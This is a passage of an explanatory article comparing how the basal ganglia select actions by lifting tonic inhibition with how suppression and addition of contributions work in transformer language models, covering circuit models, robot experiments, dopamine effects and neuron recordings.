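# Basal ganglia disinhibition and suppression circuits in transformers: central selection or tug of war

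## The problem of choosing one action, and ways to solve it

The basal ganglia are a connected group of nuclei (clusters of neurons) deep in the brain. Every living vertebrate has them, including the lamprey, whose ancestors split from the main vertebrate line about 560 million years ago. Neuroscientists have proposed many functions for the circuit. According to Humphries's encyclopedia entry *Basal Ganglia* (2014), the best current theory is that it solves a problem all these animals share, deciding what to do next. In a leading version of the theory, the basal ganglia constantly inhibit every action and release the most strongly supported one by lifting its inhibition.

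Like the basal ganglia, transformers, the neural networks behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain parts that suppress outputs. These parts could act as a central selector that receives every proposed output and lets one through. They could equally be one side of a tug of war, in which some parts push an output up, others push it down, and the result depends on the sum. Few papers compare brains and transformers on this point, so most of the comparison is inferred from two literatures that developed separately.

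### An animal that can do one thing at a time

*The Basal Ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) begins with an imaginary animal that can feed, drink or flee, but only one at a time. A separate system controls each behaviour. The systems run in parallel, and all need the same muscles. This is a selection problem, in which several systems need one limited resource at the same time and something has to determine which one gets it.

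Which action wins depends on salience, a single number for how strongly an action is supported at a given moment. The salience of feeding rises with external causes, such as food in view, and internal ones, such as low energy reserves, and falls as the animal fills up. How each signal is weighted matters as much as its raw strength. Even a faint hint of a predator should interrupt a meal, and grooming must win now and then even though it is never urgent. Redgrave and colleagues suppose that evolution sets some of these weights and experience sets the rest. The animal should stop an action when it has succeeded, when it is plainly failing, or when another action becomes more salient.

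In their account, a good selector should use these numbers to switch cleanly, so that a competitor with a slight edge wins quickly and outright. It should also prevent distortion, so that losing competitors that are still active don't affect the winner's movements. An animal can probably keep chewing safely while it flees, but it is in danger if its legs are still partly walking toward the water.

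The remaining requirement is persistence. Suppose an animal at its food is about equally hungry and thirsty. After a few mouthfuls it is slightly more thirsty than hungry, so it walks to the water. After a few sips it is slightly more hungry than thirsty, so it walks back. Redgrave and colleagues call this dithering. They propose to prevent it with positive feedback, which gives the current action a little extra support, so that a competing action needs a clear margin to replace it.

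Later work from the same modelling tradition put numbers on these ideas. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024) gives each action *i* a value *e*ᵢ between 0 (fully blocked) and 1 (fully released). An action counts as selected at 0.95 or above and as unselected below 0.05. Selection is clean when one action is in the top band and all the others are in the bottom one. With *e*_w for the winner's value, the distortion is

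d = 2(Σeᵢ − e_w) / Σeᵢ

If the winner is at 1 and the losers are at 0, distortion is 0. If one loser is partly released, at 0.2, distortion is 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33. If two actions are fully released, distortion is 1.

An animal has to choose between actions only when they exclude each other. People can walk and chew gum at the same time because the legs and jaw can be used separately, so Redgrave and colleagues infer that several selections must happen in parallel. They also place selections at several levels: a general course of action (find food), then a movement that serves it, then a pattern of muscle activity. They think copies of one standard circuit could make the selections at every level.

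### Four ways to arrange the competition

The simplest arrangement is a fixed order of priority. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots this way, with a stack of layers he called the subsumption architecture. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces one competence. A higher layer can inhibit a lower layer's output and substitute its own, but a lower layer cannot interrupt a higher one. These robots react fast and do well with a handful of goals, but the designer must fix the ranking in advance, which gets harder as goals multiply. If feeding always outranks drinking, the imaginary animal will die of thirst when there is enough food to keep it eating. In *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates* (1999), Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney find parallels between Brooks's layers and layered control in vertebrates, but conclude that adult vertebrates select more flexibly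 than a pure hierarchy allows.

Mutual inhibition selects an action without ranking the competitors. Each competitor excites the shared output and inhibits all the others. A competitor with slightly more support weakens its rivals, which then inhibit it less, so it grows stronger and weakens them further. *Consistent Implementation of Decisions in the Brain* shows this in a simulation with two competitors. Both climb at first, driven by their inputs. Once they are active enough to inhibit each other, one rises as the other falls, until one reaches the decision threshold. This winner-take-all outcome depends on the links between competitors. The review *Decision-making and action selection in insects* compares several designs that link the competitors with the older "race" model, in which each competitor climbs to a threshold independently. No single part of a mutually inhibiting network does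 the selecting, so researchers often describe the selection as emergent.

A central selector is a shared device that receives a bid from every competitor, compares the bids, and sends facilitation back to the winner and inhibition to the rest.

Redgrave and colleagues prefer a central selector for arbitrating between widely scattered systems, and their first reason is the number of connections required. In a network of mutual inhibition, each of *n* competitors needs a link to the *n* − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) connections, and adding a competitor requires 2*n* more. With a central selector, each competitor needs one connection in and one out, so the total is 2*n* and each new competitor adds two. The comparison comes from *An investigation of two mediation strategies suitable for behavioural control* (Snaith and Holland, 1990), which followed the ethologist McFarland.

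Ten competitors need 90 connections if each inhibits all the others, but only 20 with a central selector. Adding an eleventh takes 20 more connections in the first design and 2 in the second. With a hundred competitors, the totals are 9,900 and 200. Both designs need six connections for the three-behaviour animal, so central selection saves connections only when there are more than three competitors.

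The count also somewhat overstates the advantage of a central selector, because it leaves out the selector's internal wiring. Redgrave and colleagues themselves suggest that mutual inhibition operates within the basal ganglia. A central selector therefore mainly reduces the number of long connections between distant parts of the brain, while many short ones remain. For a large brain, that reduction is probably what matters most. Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space*, suggests that the need to limit wiring as brains grew may have forced vertebrates to evolve centralised structures of this sort.

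Their second reason is modularity. If one device does the selecting, evolution (or an engineer) can improve how the animal feeds without disturbing how it chooses between feeding and fleeing. If selection emerges from the whole network, a change to feeding may also change that choice, perhaps for the worse. This is a reasonable argument that a central selector would be useful, but it is weaker evidence that one exists, because many useful traits never evolve.

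They concede that selection is likely to happen throughout the brain, not only in the basal ganglia, with much of it distributed. In some invertebrate circuits, a small change of input switches the same neurons from one movement pattern to another, and the parts that switch between patterns are hard to distinguish from the parts that produce movement. Jellyfish manage largely without specialised selectors, according to Prescott. The jellyfish *Aurelia aurita* has one nerve net for swimming and another for feeding, with few connections between them, and activity in the feeding net can slow or speed up the swimming rhythm. Selection in a natural or artificial system is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a central selector.

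In the fourth arrangement, additive competition, components push an output in different directions and their sum determines the result. It is not among the three designs in the 1999 paper, though roboticists were already using it. In *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation* (Arkin, 1989), each behaviour of a mobile robot computes a velocity vector from current sensor data: one toward the goal, one away from each obstacle, one toward the middle of the path. The controller adds the vectors and drives accordingly. Arkin remarks that this apparently naive method works quite well. The robot travelled down corridors without any model of a corridor, because both walls pushed it toward the centre while another vector pushed it forward.

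Adding the pushes from different behaviours can leave a robot stuck when they cancel. Arkin describes a robot that must move ahead, stay on the sidewalk and avoid obstacles. When an obstacle blocks the whole sidewalk, the robot stops. One fix is to signal that the robot has stalled, so that the stay-on-path behaviour weakens its push and the robot can go round. Another is to add a small random push that moves it away from the point where the pushes balance. If these fail, a higher-level planner finds a new route.

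Additive competition and mutual inhibition are easy to confuse because both involve opposition, but competitors suppress each other in mutual inhibition and act only on a shared output in additive competition. Suppose one competitor has a strength of 3 and another has a strength of 2. Under strong mutual inhibition, the first silences the second and the output receives 3. Removing the loser leaves the output at 3. If the two instead push a shared output in opposite directions, with no links between them, both remain at full strength and the output receives 3 − 2 = 1. Removing the weaker one then triples the output. This effect of losing competitors on the result, which Redgrave and colleagues call distortion, is part of how an additive system normally works.

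A system that sums its outputs at the end can still have a selector earlier on. The robot in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation* also adds up motor vectors, but it first multiplies each one by its release value *e*ᵢ. When selection is clean, all the terms but one are close to zero before the addition. An adding step is therefore little evidence against a selector, and one has to check whether anything suppresses the losing actions before the sum.

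Behaviour alone may not settle the question either, because different circuits can produce much the same choices. The insect review reports an analysis by Bogacz and colleagues of three coupled designs, one with mutual inhibition and two with other wirings. With suitable settings, simplified versions of all three reduce approximately to the same one-dimensional model, so telling them apart requires examining the circuits themselves.

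### How a transformer produces the next token

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. Every layer adds its output to the vector at each token position, and this running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

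A transformer processes information with attention heads, which move it between token positions, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) sublayers, which transform the vector at each position separately. Researchers search the resulting activations for features, which are directions or learned units that respond to an identifiable concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that strengthening or weakening a feature should change behaviour connected with its concept.

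After the last layer the stream is a plain sum:

final stream = token embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

The model rescales this vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, one score for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. Token *i* with logit *x*ᵢ gets

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

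The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities (*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, 2025), so a component that raises one token's logit by 1 relative to the other's multiplies the odds of that token over the other by about 2.7.

To learn what a component does, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove or neutralise it and see what changes. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) does this in a model that fills in Sudoku-type number grids. One head lowers the logit of any digit already present in its columns. Replacing the head's output with its average raised the suppressed logits by about 1.43, while control logits fell by 0.17.

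A transformer's components add their contributions to a shared stream by design, and Barez and colleagues give this as a main reason why researchers can take the model apart at all. The additivity is slightly approximate because the rescaling depends on the whole stream, so contributions add up exactly only when the scale is held fixed for a given input. The transformer also faces a pure form of the selection problem, because only one token can come next.

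The wiring argument for a central selector does not carry over to transformers, because any layer can read what any earlier layer wrote to the residual stream, so a new competitor needs no dedicated connection to each rival. Mutual inhibition in the strict sense is also hard to achieve, because heads in the same layer work in parallel without affecting each other, and information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A later component can cancel what an earlier one wrote, but the two cannot keep inhibiting each other until one wins. At most, successive layers could imitate a few rounds of this contest. Training could still produce a central selector, but addition is the default, and any claim of a more elaborate mechanism needs evidence.

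### Five tests of resemblance

Redgrave and colleagues wrote about vertebrates and offered no test for machines, but their model is specific enough that we can draw five questions from it to ask about any other system.

1. Is there a block before any competitor is active? The output nuclei, the basal ganglia regions that send inhibition to the rest of the brain, are active at rest. This constant activity is tonic inhibition. The counterpart in a transformer would be suppression that is present by default, before anything in the text calls for it.

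2. Does the winner get through because something lifts the block? This is disinhibition. A component that overcomes a block with a larger push of its own would fail the test, even if the resulting token were the same. The suppressing component itself has to go quiet.

3. Do shared parts receive all the bids? Signals from nearly the whole cortex, and from much else, converge on the basal ganglia. In a transformer, ablating a shared selector should disturb many unrelated choices. The residual stream cannot count as one, since it carries everything and compares nothing.

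4. Does the system compare bids on one scale? Redgrave and colleagues call for a common currency, and suggest that the overall intensity of firing in a group of neurons might carry salience while the pattern of firing carries the content. Logits are a common scale as well, but any set of numbers that can be added together has one, so a pass here means little.

5. Does the system cut losers off from the output? In the model, inhibition of losing actions stays in place or increases. In a transformer a contribution stays in the stream unless a later component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this, perhaps to free up space.

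Some of the questions distinguish the arrangements better than others. Only the resting block and its removal are specific to the basal ganglia model, since a central selector could work without either by boosting the winner directly. The answers in the table are inferences from the definitions of the arrangements, not findings from the papers.

| Question | Fixed priority | Mutual inhibition | Additive competition | Central selector in general | Basal ganglia model |
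|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block at rest? | No | No | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Winner released by lifting it? | No | No | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Shared parts receive all bids? | No | No | Only the output itself | Yes | Yes |
| One scale? | No, rank decides | In effect | In effect | Yes | Yes |
| Losers cut off? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

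## How the basal ganglia hold back every action and release one

In the basal ganglia model, an action goes ahead when the output nuclei stop inhibiting it while continuing to inhibit the others.

### The path from cortex to movement

The brain regions that can prompt an action, which Redgrave and colleagues call command systems, are scattered from the cortex to the brainstem. Each connects directly to the motor areas, and many of these connections branch on the way. A thick branch continues toward the muscles and a finer one goes to the basal ganglia, which therefore seem to receive a copy of each signal.

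The copies arrive at two nuclei, the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus (STN). The striatum, by far the larger, receives excitatory signals from almost the entire cortex, from limbic areas involved in emotion and motivation, and from the brainstem by way of the thalamus, a relay between the cortex and the rest of the brain. At any moment most striatal neurons are in an inactive "down-state" and need much simultaneous input before they can fire. *A robot model of the basal ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2006) suggests that this filters out weakly supported requests. The STN is tiny, and it is the only nucleus of the basal ganglia whose neurons excite the others.

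From there the signals converge on the output nuclei, the GPi and SNr. Striatal neurons inhibit these nuclei, and STN neurons excite them. The external globus pallidus (GPe) lies between the input and output nuclei. The striatum inhibits it, the STN excites it, and it inhibits both the STN and the output nuclei. The output nuclei inhibit parts of the thalamus that connect back to the cortex, as well as motor areas in the brainstem, including the superior colliculus, which turns the eyes and head toward things.

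The path from the striatum to the output nuclei narrows sharply. In *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020) simulated the monkey's nuclei in their natural proportions. Each action had 10,576 striatal projection neurons, 32 STN neurons, 100 GPe neurons and 56 output neurons, or almost 190 striatal neurons for every output neuron.

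### Disinhibition

In primates, the output neurons of the basal ganglia fire about 60 times a second even at rest (Humphries and Gurney, 2021, *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*). They release the inhibitory transmitter GABA, so this steady firing inhibits every neuron they contact. In papers from 1985 and 1990, Chevalier and Deniau proposed that the striatum influences behaviour by interrupting this inhibition. When striatal neurons fire, they silence output neurons, which frees the neurons downstream to respond to whatever else excites them.

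Two inhibitory links in a row therefore act like an excitatory one, except that exciting a neuron can make it fire, whereas disinhibiting it only allows other signals to do so. Releasing a car's handbrake doesn't move the car unless the engine is running or the road slopes. Similarly, a command system still has to send its command along its direct connection after the basal ganglia have unblocked the route. *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device* (Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, 1998) describes the basal ganglia as holding a veto over the systems that seek access to the muscles, and lifting it for the selected action.

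The basal ganglia's veto over actions helps to explain why stimulating neurons there can evoke a movement at once, yet damage to the basal ganglia does not prevent movement. According to Humphries and Gurney, many researchers had concluded by the late 1990s that the circuit selects movements without initiating them. A review from the Karolinska Institute, co-authored by Wikström, applies the idea to motor programs in the brainstem and spinal cord, including those for walking, posture, eye movements, chewing and swallowing. The output nuclei inhibit these programs, and activity in the striatum can release them.

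### The direct and indirect pathways

Disinhibition explains how the basal ganglia release an action, but not how they select the right one. Albin, Young and Penney published the best-known account of the wiring in 1989, mainly to explain movement disorders. Their account divides the striatum's neurons into two populations with opposite effects.

Direct-pathway neurons promote movement by inhibiting the output nuclei, which themselves inhibit movement. Indirect-pathway neurons inhibit the external globus pallidus (GPe), which then inhibits the subthalamic nucleus (STN) less. The STN excites the output nuclei more, and movement becomes harder. Dopamine, which midbrain neurons release into the striatum, strengthens the response of direct-pathway neurons through D1 receptors and weakens that of indirect-pathway neurons through D2 receptors. In Parkinson's disease, the dopamine neurons die, so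 the direct pathway weakens, the indirect pathway strengthens, and the output nuclei inhibit movement too much.

In this account, the circuit works like an accelerator and a brake. The account predicts how much an animal will move, but it doesn't specify how feeding, drinking and fleeing compete. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I* (Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, 2001) regroups the same connections into two pathways to model that competition. The D1 neurons and the STN act on the output nuclei to pick the winning action, forming the selection pathway. A control pathway, in which the D2 neurons and the STN act on the GPe, keeps the selection pathway within its working range. The D2 neurons therefore help regulate selection in this model, whereas the 1989 account treated them as a brake on movement.

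Both accounts treat the two populations of striatal neurons as separate, but in monkeys they are poorly separated. Girard and colleagues cite anatomical work showing that more than 80% of monkey striatal neurons connect to both the GPe and the output nuclei. They built this overlap into a simulation and fitted the model to anatomy and resting activity. They did not assume that the circuit selects anything, but the simulation still selected actions. When they disrupted parts of the circuit, they found that the combination of striatal inhibition and STN excitation at the output nuclei was instrumental in selection, as was inhibition within the striatum. This supports the selection pathway better than a simulation designed to select would. It also suggests that the pattern of connections matters more than a strict division between D1 and D2 neurons.

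### The 2001 model

The model gives each candidate action a channel, which is a group of neurons in every nucleus. Activity in the channel's input represents the action's salience. Striatal neurons inhibit only their own channel's output neurons, while STN neurons excite the output neurons of all channels. Because output neurons hold back actions, input to one channel reduces the inhibition of its own action through the striatum and increases the inhibition of every action through the STN. Neuroscientists call this pattern off-centre, on-surround. The channel in which striatal inhibition most outweighs STN excitation wins.

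Gurney and colleagues worked this out mathematically in the companion paper, *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. II* (2001). Prescott and colleagues list the equations with the same parameter values. One unit stands for a channel's whole population of neurons in a nucleus, and its activation *a* moves toward its net input *u*:

da/dt = −k(a − u)

Once the unit has settled, *a* equals *u*. Its output, which represents the average firing rate, is *a* minus the threshold θ, limited to between 0 and 1. A unit with a positive threshold does not respond to weak input. The model produces tonic inhibition by using negative thresholds, which keep units active without any input.

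In the table, *c*ᵢ is the cortical input to channel *i*, λ is the dopamine level (normally 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1), and Σ*t* is the STN's output summed over all channels.

| Unit for channel *i* | Output | Net input | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum, D1 neurons | *p*ᵢ | (1 + λ)*c*ᵢ | 0.2 |
| Striatum, D2 neurons | *q*ᵢ | (1 − λ)*c*ᵢ | 0.2 |
| STN | *t*ᵢ | *c*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ | −0.25 |
| GPe | *g*ᵢ | 0.9Σ*t* − *q*ᵢ | −0.2 |
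| Output nuclei | *y*ᵢ | 0.9Σ*t* − *p*ᵢ − 0.3*g*ᵢ | −0.2 |

With no salience on any of five channels, an output unit starts from the 0.2 that its threshold provides. The STN adds 0.041 and the GPe takes away 0.072, so the output settles at 0.169. Prescott and colleagues treat this resting level as a complete block. They turn output into the release value *e*ᵢ, which multiplies the action's motor command:

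eᵢ = 1 − yᵢ / 0.169 (kept between 0 and 1)

Now suppose that one channel receives a cortical input of 0.5 and the other four receive nothing. The active channel's D1 neurons produce 0.4, and its output falls to 0.049, which gives a release value of 0.71. The extra STN excitation meanwhile pushes the four idle channels up to 0.389, more than twice their resting level. (These figures follow from solving the equations, not from a published simulation.)

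Humphries and Gurney extended the model in 2002 with a loop through the thalamus. When part of the thalamus is released, it excites the motor cortex, which then adds to the same channel's cortical input. With this loop, the winning channel's output in the example reaches 0 and the idle channels' outputs rise to about 0.54. The loop also provides the positive feedback that prevents dithering.

### A toy version

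A single line of arithmetic reproduces the main behaviour. It is a simplification, with no GPe, thalamus, dopamine or passage of time, and its numbers are chosen for convenience:

outputᵢ = max(0, 0.2 + 0.5 × sum of saliences − 1.5 × salienceᵢ)

The 0.2 is the tonic inhibition. The next term is the STN's diffuse excitation, which grows with every bid, and the last is the focused inhibition from the striatum. An output of zero means the action is released.

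| Case | Saliences | Outputs | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0, 0.2 | Action 2 |
| Action 1 becomes urgent | 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0.15, 0.45 | Action 1 |
| Three more rivals join the first case | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | None |

In the second case, action 2 loses control although its own salience has not changed. The new bid raises the diffuse term from 0.6 to 0.85, and action 2's focused inhibition can no longer cancel it. Humphries and Gurney describe the same sequence in the full model. A stronger request excites all the output channels, which cancels the current selection, while its own striatal signal silences the output neurons for the newly selected action. Redgrave and colleagues cite evidence that the STN's excitation reaches the output nuclei before the striatum's inhibition does. If so, the circuit stops the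 old action shortly before it starts the new one.

The second case also contains a small failure, because two strong bids are close together. Action 2's output of 0.15 is below the resting level of 0.2, so by the robot's rule action 2 would still be a quarter released and would distort action 1.

### Capacity scaling

The third case in the table fails because the diffuse term has doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, even though action 2 is still the most salient by the same margin as before. An animal with this circuit would freeze whenever it had several reasonable things to do.

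The full model limits the problem with a loop between the STN and GPe. The more the STN excites the GPe, the more the GPe inhibits the STN. Gurney and colleagues call the result capacity scaling. In the toy version, a loop that held the diffuse term at 0.6 would return action 2's output to zero and leave each of the three new rivals blocked at 0.2.

The equations show how strong the effect is. If *m* channels are equally active and the rest idle, the STN's total output is

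Σt = m(c + q + 0.05) / (1 + 0.9m)

In a circuit with ten channels, where each active channel receives a cortical input of 0.5, going from one active channel to ten raises total STN output only from 0.39 to 0.75. Without the GPe's inhibition of the STN, even idle channels would add 0.25 each, and the total would rise from 3.0 to 7.5.

Gurney and colleagues had already tested an early version of the model in their 1998 paper by cutting that link. They introduced three competitors one after another, with saliences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The intact circuit selected the first, kept it selected when the weaker second arrived, and switched to the third. With the link cut, adding the 0.5 competitor increased the inhibition of the 0.6 one, and the circuit no longer released winners properly. The test shows that the model depends on the loop, but a simulation can't establish whether brains use the loop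 for this purpose.

Humphries and Gurney write that the loop keeps the output responsive to the striatum however many competitors join. Their claim holds for the STN's total, which levels off, but extra competitors still make it harder for any channel to win. Prescott and colleagues call this "selection limiting" and saw it in their robot, which sat idle for about 20 seconds of one trial while its best-supported action had weak support and another had almost as much. In the equations, when three channels tie at 0.5, none of them is released from rest.

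### Testing the selector in a robot

A simulation with hand-picked inputs can show that the largest input produces the smallest output. Prescott and colleagues tested whether this mechanism could control a robot's behaviour when the inputs came from noisy sensors and depended on what the robot had just done. They used the extended model to control a Khepera, a wheeled robot 6 centimetres across with a gripper arm, in a walled arena 55 centimetres square. Small cylinders stood for food and lit corners for nests. The task imitated the way a hungry rat in an unfamiliar box keeps to the walls at first and later carries food to a sheltered corner.

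The robot had five possible actions: looking for a cylinder, picking one up, looking for a wall, following a wall, and putting a cylinder down. A simulated "fear" declined with time, and a simulated "hunger" grew until the robot delivered a cylinder. The salience of each action was a weighted sum. For two of them it was

seek = −0.12 × cylinder − 0.12 × gripper − 0.06 × fear + 0.45 × hunger

pick up = 0.21 × cylinder − 0.15 × gripper − 0.18 × fear + 0.18 × hunger + 0.78 × busy + 0.25

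Here "cylinder" is 1 if the robot detects one nearby and −1 if not, and "gripper" is 1 or −1 depending on whether the robot is holding something. With hunger at 1, fear at 0 and no cylinder in range, seeking scores 0.69 and picking up scores 0.37. When a cylinder comes into range, the scores become 0.45 and 0.79, and the robot switches from seeking to picking up.

The "busy" term stops the robot from abandoning a cylinder it is about to grasp. The robot has to back away to make room for its arm, and then it can no longer detect the cylinder. The salience of seeking rises back to 0.69, and without the busy signal the salience of picking up would fall to 0.37. The signal adds 0.78 while the pick-up is in progress, which keeps it going. Operating systems often handle such cases with a lock that excludes all rivals until a task has finished. Prescott and colleagues preferred extra salience because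 a much stronger request, such as one to escape, can still interrupt the pick-up.

Over five five-minute trials, the robot selected an action cleanly on 84.4% of time steps, partially on 9.7%, and not at all on 5.9%. When an action was fully selected, the losing actions did not distort it. On about a tenth of the steps, the current action stayed in control even though another had become more salient, which is the persistence that the thalamic loop should produce. The robot followed the walls while fear was high, then collected cylinders and took them to a lit corner.

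This is decent evidence that the circuit can select actions as its designers propose, but weaker evidence about animals, because the salience weights were chosen by hand and adjusted while watching the robot. A different selector given the same weights might also have worked. However, Prescott and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which a version of the model selected actions better than a standard winner-take-all mechanism in a robotic survival task.

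### Several strong saliences at once

In the more revealing experiment, Prescott and colleagues added 0.4 to the salience of every action at every step, and the robot failed. This left the differences between actions unchanged, so a device that picks the action with the highest salience would have chosen exactly as before. The basal ganglia model chose differently because each action's output depends on the overall level of salience as well as on the differences.

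In five two-minute trials, the robot never completed a foraging sequence. It moved slowly and tentatively between actions, and parts of losing actions mixed with the winning one. It then became trapped in a loop where it approached a cylinder, backed away to lower its arm, went back to seeking, and approached the cylinder again.

The trap began when the cylinder went out of range. The salience of seeking rose, and the output nuclei briefly released both seeking and picking up. In the model, releasing a rival action reduces the thalamic feedback to the winner. The pick-up action needed that feedback to run its internal clock, so the clock stopped, which ended the busy signal. The salience of picking up then collapsed, and seeking took over.

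Prescott and colleagues see parallels with how animals behave in conflict situations. The resemblance is suggestive, though the details of the trap depend on an engineered clock and gripper. More generally, the selector works within a range of saliences. In a separate test without the robot, they ran the model on 10,000 pairs of saliences. Selection was clean for 78.6% of the pairs, and the problems were concentrated in pairs where both saliences were high (above about 0.6) and closely matched. The robot normally spent little time in that region.

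### Too little and too much dopamine

Dopamine makes it easier for the output nuclei to release an action. At a cortical input of 0.5 and no dopamine, the D1 and D2 neurons both produce 0.3. With the dopamine level λ at 0.2, D1 neurons produce 0.4 and D2 neurons 0.2, and with λ at 0.4 they produce 0.5 and 0.1. The increased D1 activity directly inhibits the channel's output neurons, and the reduced D2 activity lets the GPe inhibit them more.

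In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, the same group ran the robot at 18 levels of λ, with five two-minute trials at each. To succeed, the robot had to find and follow a wall and later deliver a cylinder to a nest. It succeeded in all 30 trials with λ between 0.20 and 0.28. It failed every trial at 0.12 or below and every trial at 0.46, the highest level.

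With too little dopamine, the output nuclei only partly released the winning action, so the robot moved slowly. At a dopamine level of 0.03, it stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial, although its simulated motivations were strong enough to make it act. At slightly higher levels, it often began to pick up a cylinder but stopped too soon.

With too much dopamine, losing actions leaked into the winner's movements. The robot sometimes tried to do two things at once, but more often it switched actions too readily. The leak pushed it off course, so it lost contact with the wall and the salience of following the wall fell. To check that the leak was responsible, the researchers ran the same trials with a filter that released the winner fully and blocked all losers. At high dopamine levels, the filtered robot followed the wall for 45 seconds before it went foraging, compared with 32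 seconds for the unfiltered one. At λ of 0.40 and 0.43, successful unfiltered runs took an average of 21 bouts of behaviour to complete the task, compared with 9 in filtered runs and a minimum of 7.

Strong saliences made things worse for the robot when dopamine was high, but they partly made up for low dopamine. Similarly, stripes painted on the floor can help people with Parkinson's disease start walking, and some move almost normally when they have to escape from a fire. This may be because, as in the model, a strong enough salience can still silence the output neurons when dopamine no longer amplifies it.

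### How dopamine could set saliences through learning

The robot did not learn, and its dopamine level stayed constant within a trial. In animals, dopamine neurons also fire in short bursts, which are probably how experience changes saliences.

Redgrave and colleagues report that the dopamine bursts begin 50 to 100 milliseconds after a new or rewarding event, usually before the eyes move to bring the event into view. If a signal regularly comes before a reward, the burst gradually moves from the reward to the signal. Many researchers therefore interpret the bursts as a prediction error, the difference between the reward the animal receives and the reward it expected.

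A prediction error can adjust an action's salience by changing the strength of connections from cortex to striatum. Suppose an animal presses a lever when a light comes on, and food unexpectedly appears. The cortical neurons that respond to the light and the striatal neurons in the channel for pressing have just been active together, and the resulting burst of dopamine strengthens the connections between them. Next time, the light produces more activity in that channel, so pressing has higher salience and is more likely to be selected. If food stops coming, the error becomes negative, the connections weaken, and pressing gradually loses its advantage. Humphries and Gurney report that their group's work on the 2001 model culminated in a theory of this kind, covering both the learning of action selection and its extinction. Girard and colleagues note that in many models of reward learning,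 the direct pathway learns when to act and the indirect pathway learns when to hold back.

Spaun, a simulated brain of 2.5 million neurons by Eliasmith and colleagues, uses a version of the 2001 model to select actions in all its tasks. It also has to learn, because the action that suits a situation can change with the task. Adjustable connections from cortex to striatum let it relearn which action to choose, while the selection circuit stays the same.

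Redgrave and colleagues suggested that the bursts, whether or not they also support learning, may help an animal switch, since they coincide with the moments when it should stop what it is doing and attend to something new. On this reading, a trained animal shows no burst at the reward because the signal has already interrupted it and a second interruption would serve no purpose.

### When the output is stuck

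If the output nuclei hold back every action, a disorder that keeps their output high should prevent all actions, and one that keeps it low should make some actions impossible to suppress.

The first disorder is akinesia, a lack of movement. It occurs in animals after severe loss of dopamine and in advanced Parkinson's disease. Redgrave and colleagues attribute it to a general failure to remove inhibition. A strong enough stimulus can overcome the block, which shows that the command systems and muscles still work. For example, rats made akinetic by damage to the dopamine system swim when plunged into icy water.

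Experimenters have produced the opposite disorder with drugs. Muscimol, which imitates GABA, silences the output neurons when injected into a rat's SNr. Picrotoxin, which blocks GABA, stops those neurons from inhibiting the superior colliculus when injected there. Either drug frees the colliculus from this inhibition, and the rat then turns toward anything that touches its whiskers and bites it if it can. A normal rat soon ignores a repeated harmless touch, but these rats respond every time. Similar treatments make monkeys move their eyes compulsively.

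These experiments support disinhibition more directly than the robot does, because they change the basal ganglia's output and the behaviour changes as predicted. But they test only the block and its removal at one target, not competition between channels. Other recordings and lesions have also led to objections to the model.

The rats with jammed outputs have no trouble coordinating the head and mouth to catch a moving object, although no changing signal from the output nuclei can be guiding them. Redgrave and colleagues conclude that circuits elsewhere in the brain probably organise the movement, while the basal ganglia determine whether it happens.

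## What recordings and lesions say about the disinhibition model

The drug injections in rats showed that removing the output nuclei's inhibition can release a behaviour. They did not show how output neurons fire in an undisturbed animal, whether the two striatal pathways have opposite effects, or whether the basal ganglia choose the behaviour at all. Researchers have since tested all three, and the results support some parts of the model much better than others.

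### Output neurons that fire faster during movement

If an action starts when output neurons pause, recordings made around a movement should show pauses. They do, but they also show many increases in firing. Humphries (2025), in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, collects reports of these increases from a range of tasks and notes that they are as closely timed to the action as the decreases. Humphries helped extend the 2001 model, but concludes in this paper that disinhibition is not the key to how basal ganglia output works.

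Some of the most detailed recordings come from Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025), in *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*. They trained mice to reach through a slit, grasp a food pellet, pull it back and handle it, and they recorded 646 neurons in the SNr of 17 mice. They divided the task into nine time windows and found that 629 neurons changed their firing in at least one. Of these, 72% slowed or paused in some window, 88% sped up in some window, and 60% did both. One neuron might pause during the reach and fire faster while the mouse handled the food, and another might do the reverse.

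These changes followed individual movements, not the whole sequence. When a mouse reached twice in quick succession, the reaching pattern appeared twice. When it gave up a reach early, neurons that normally paused as the paw began to pull back did not pause. When it had no pellet to handle, the pauses that normally came with handling were missing.

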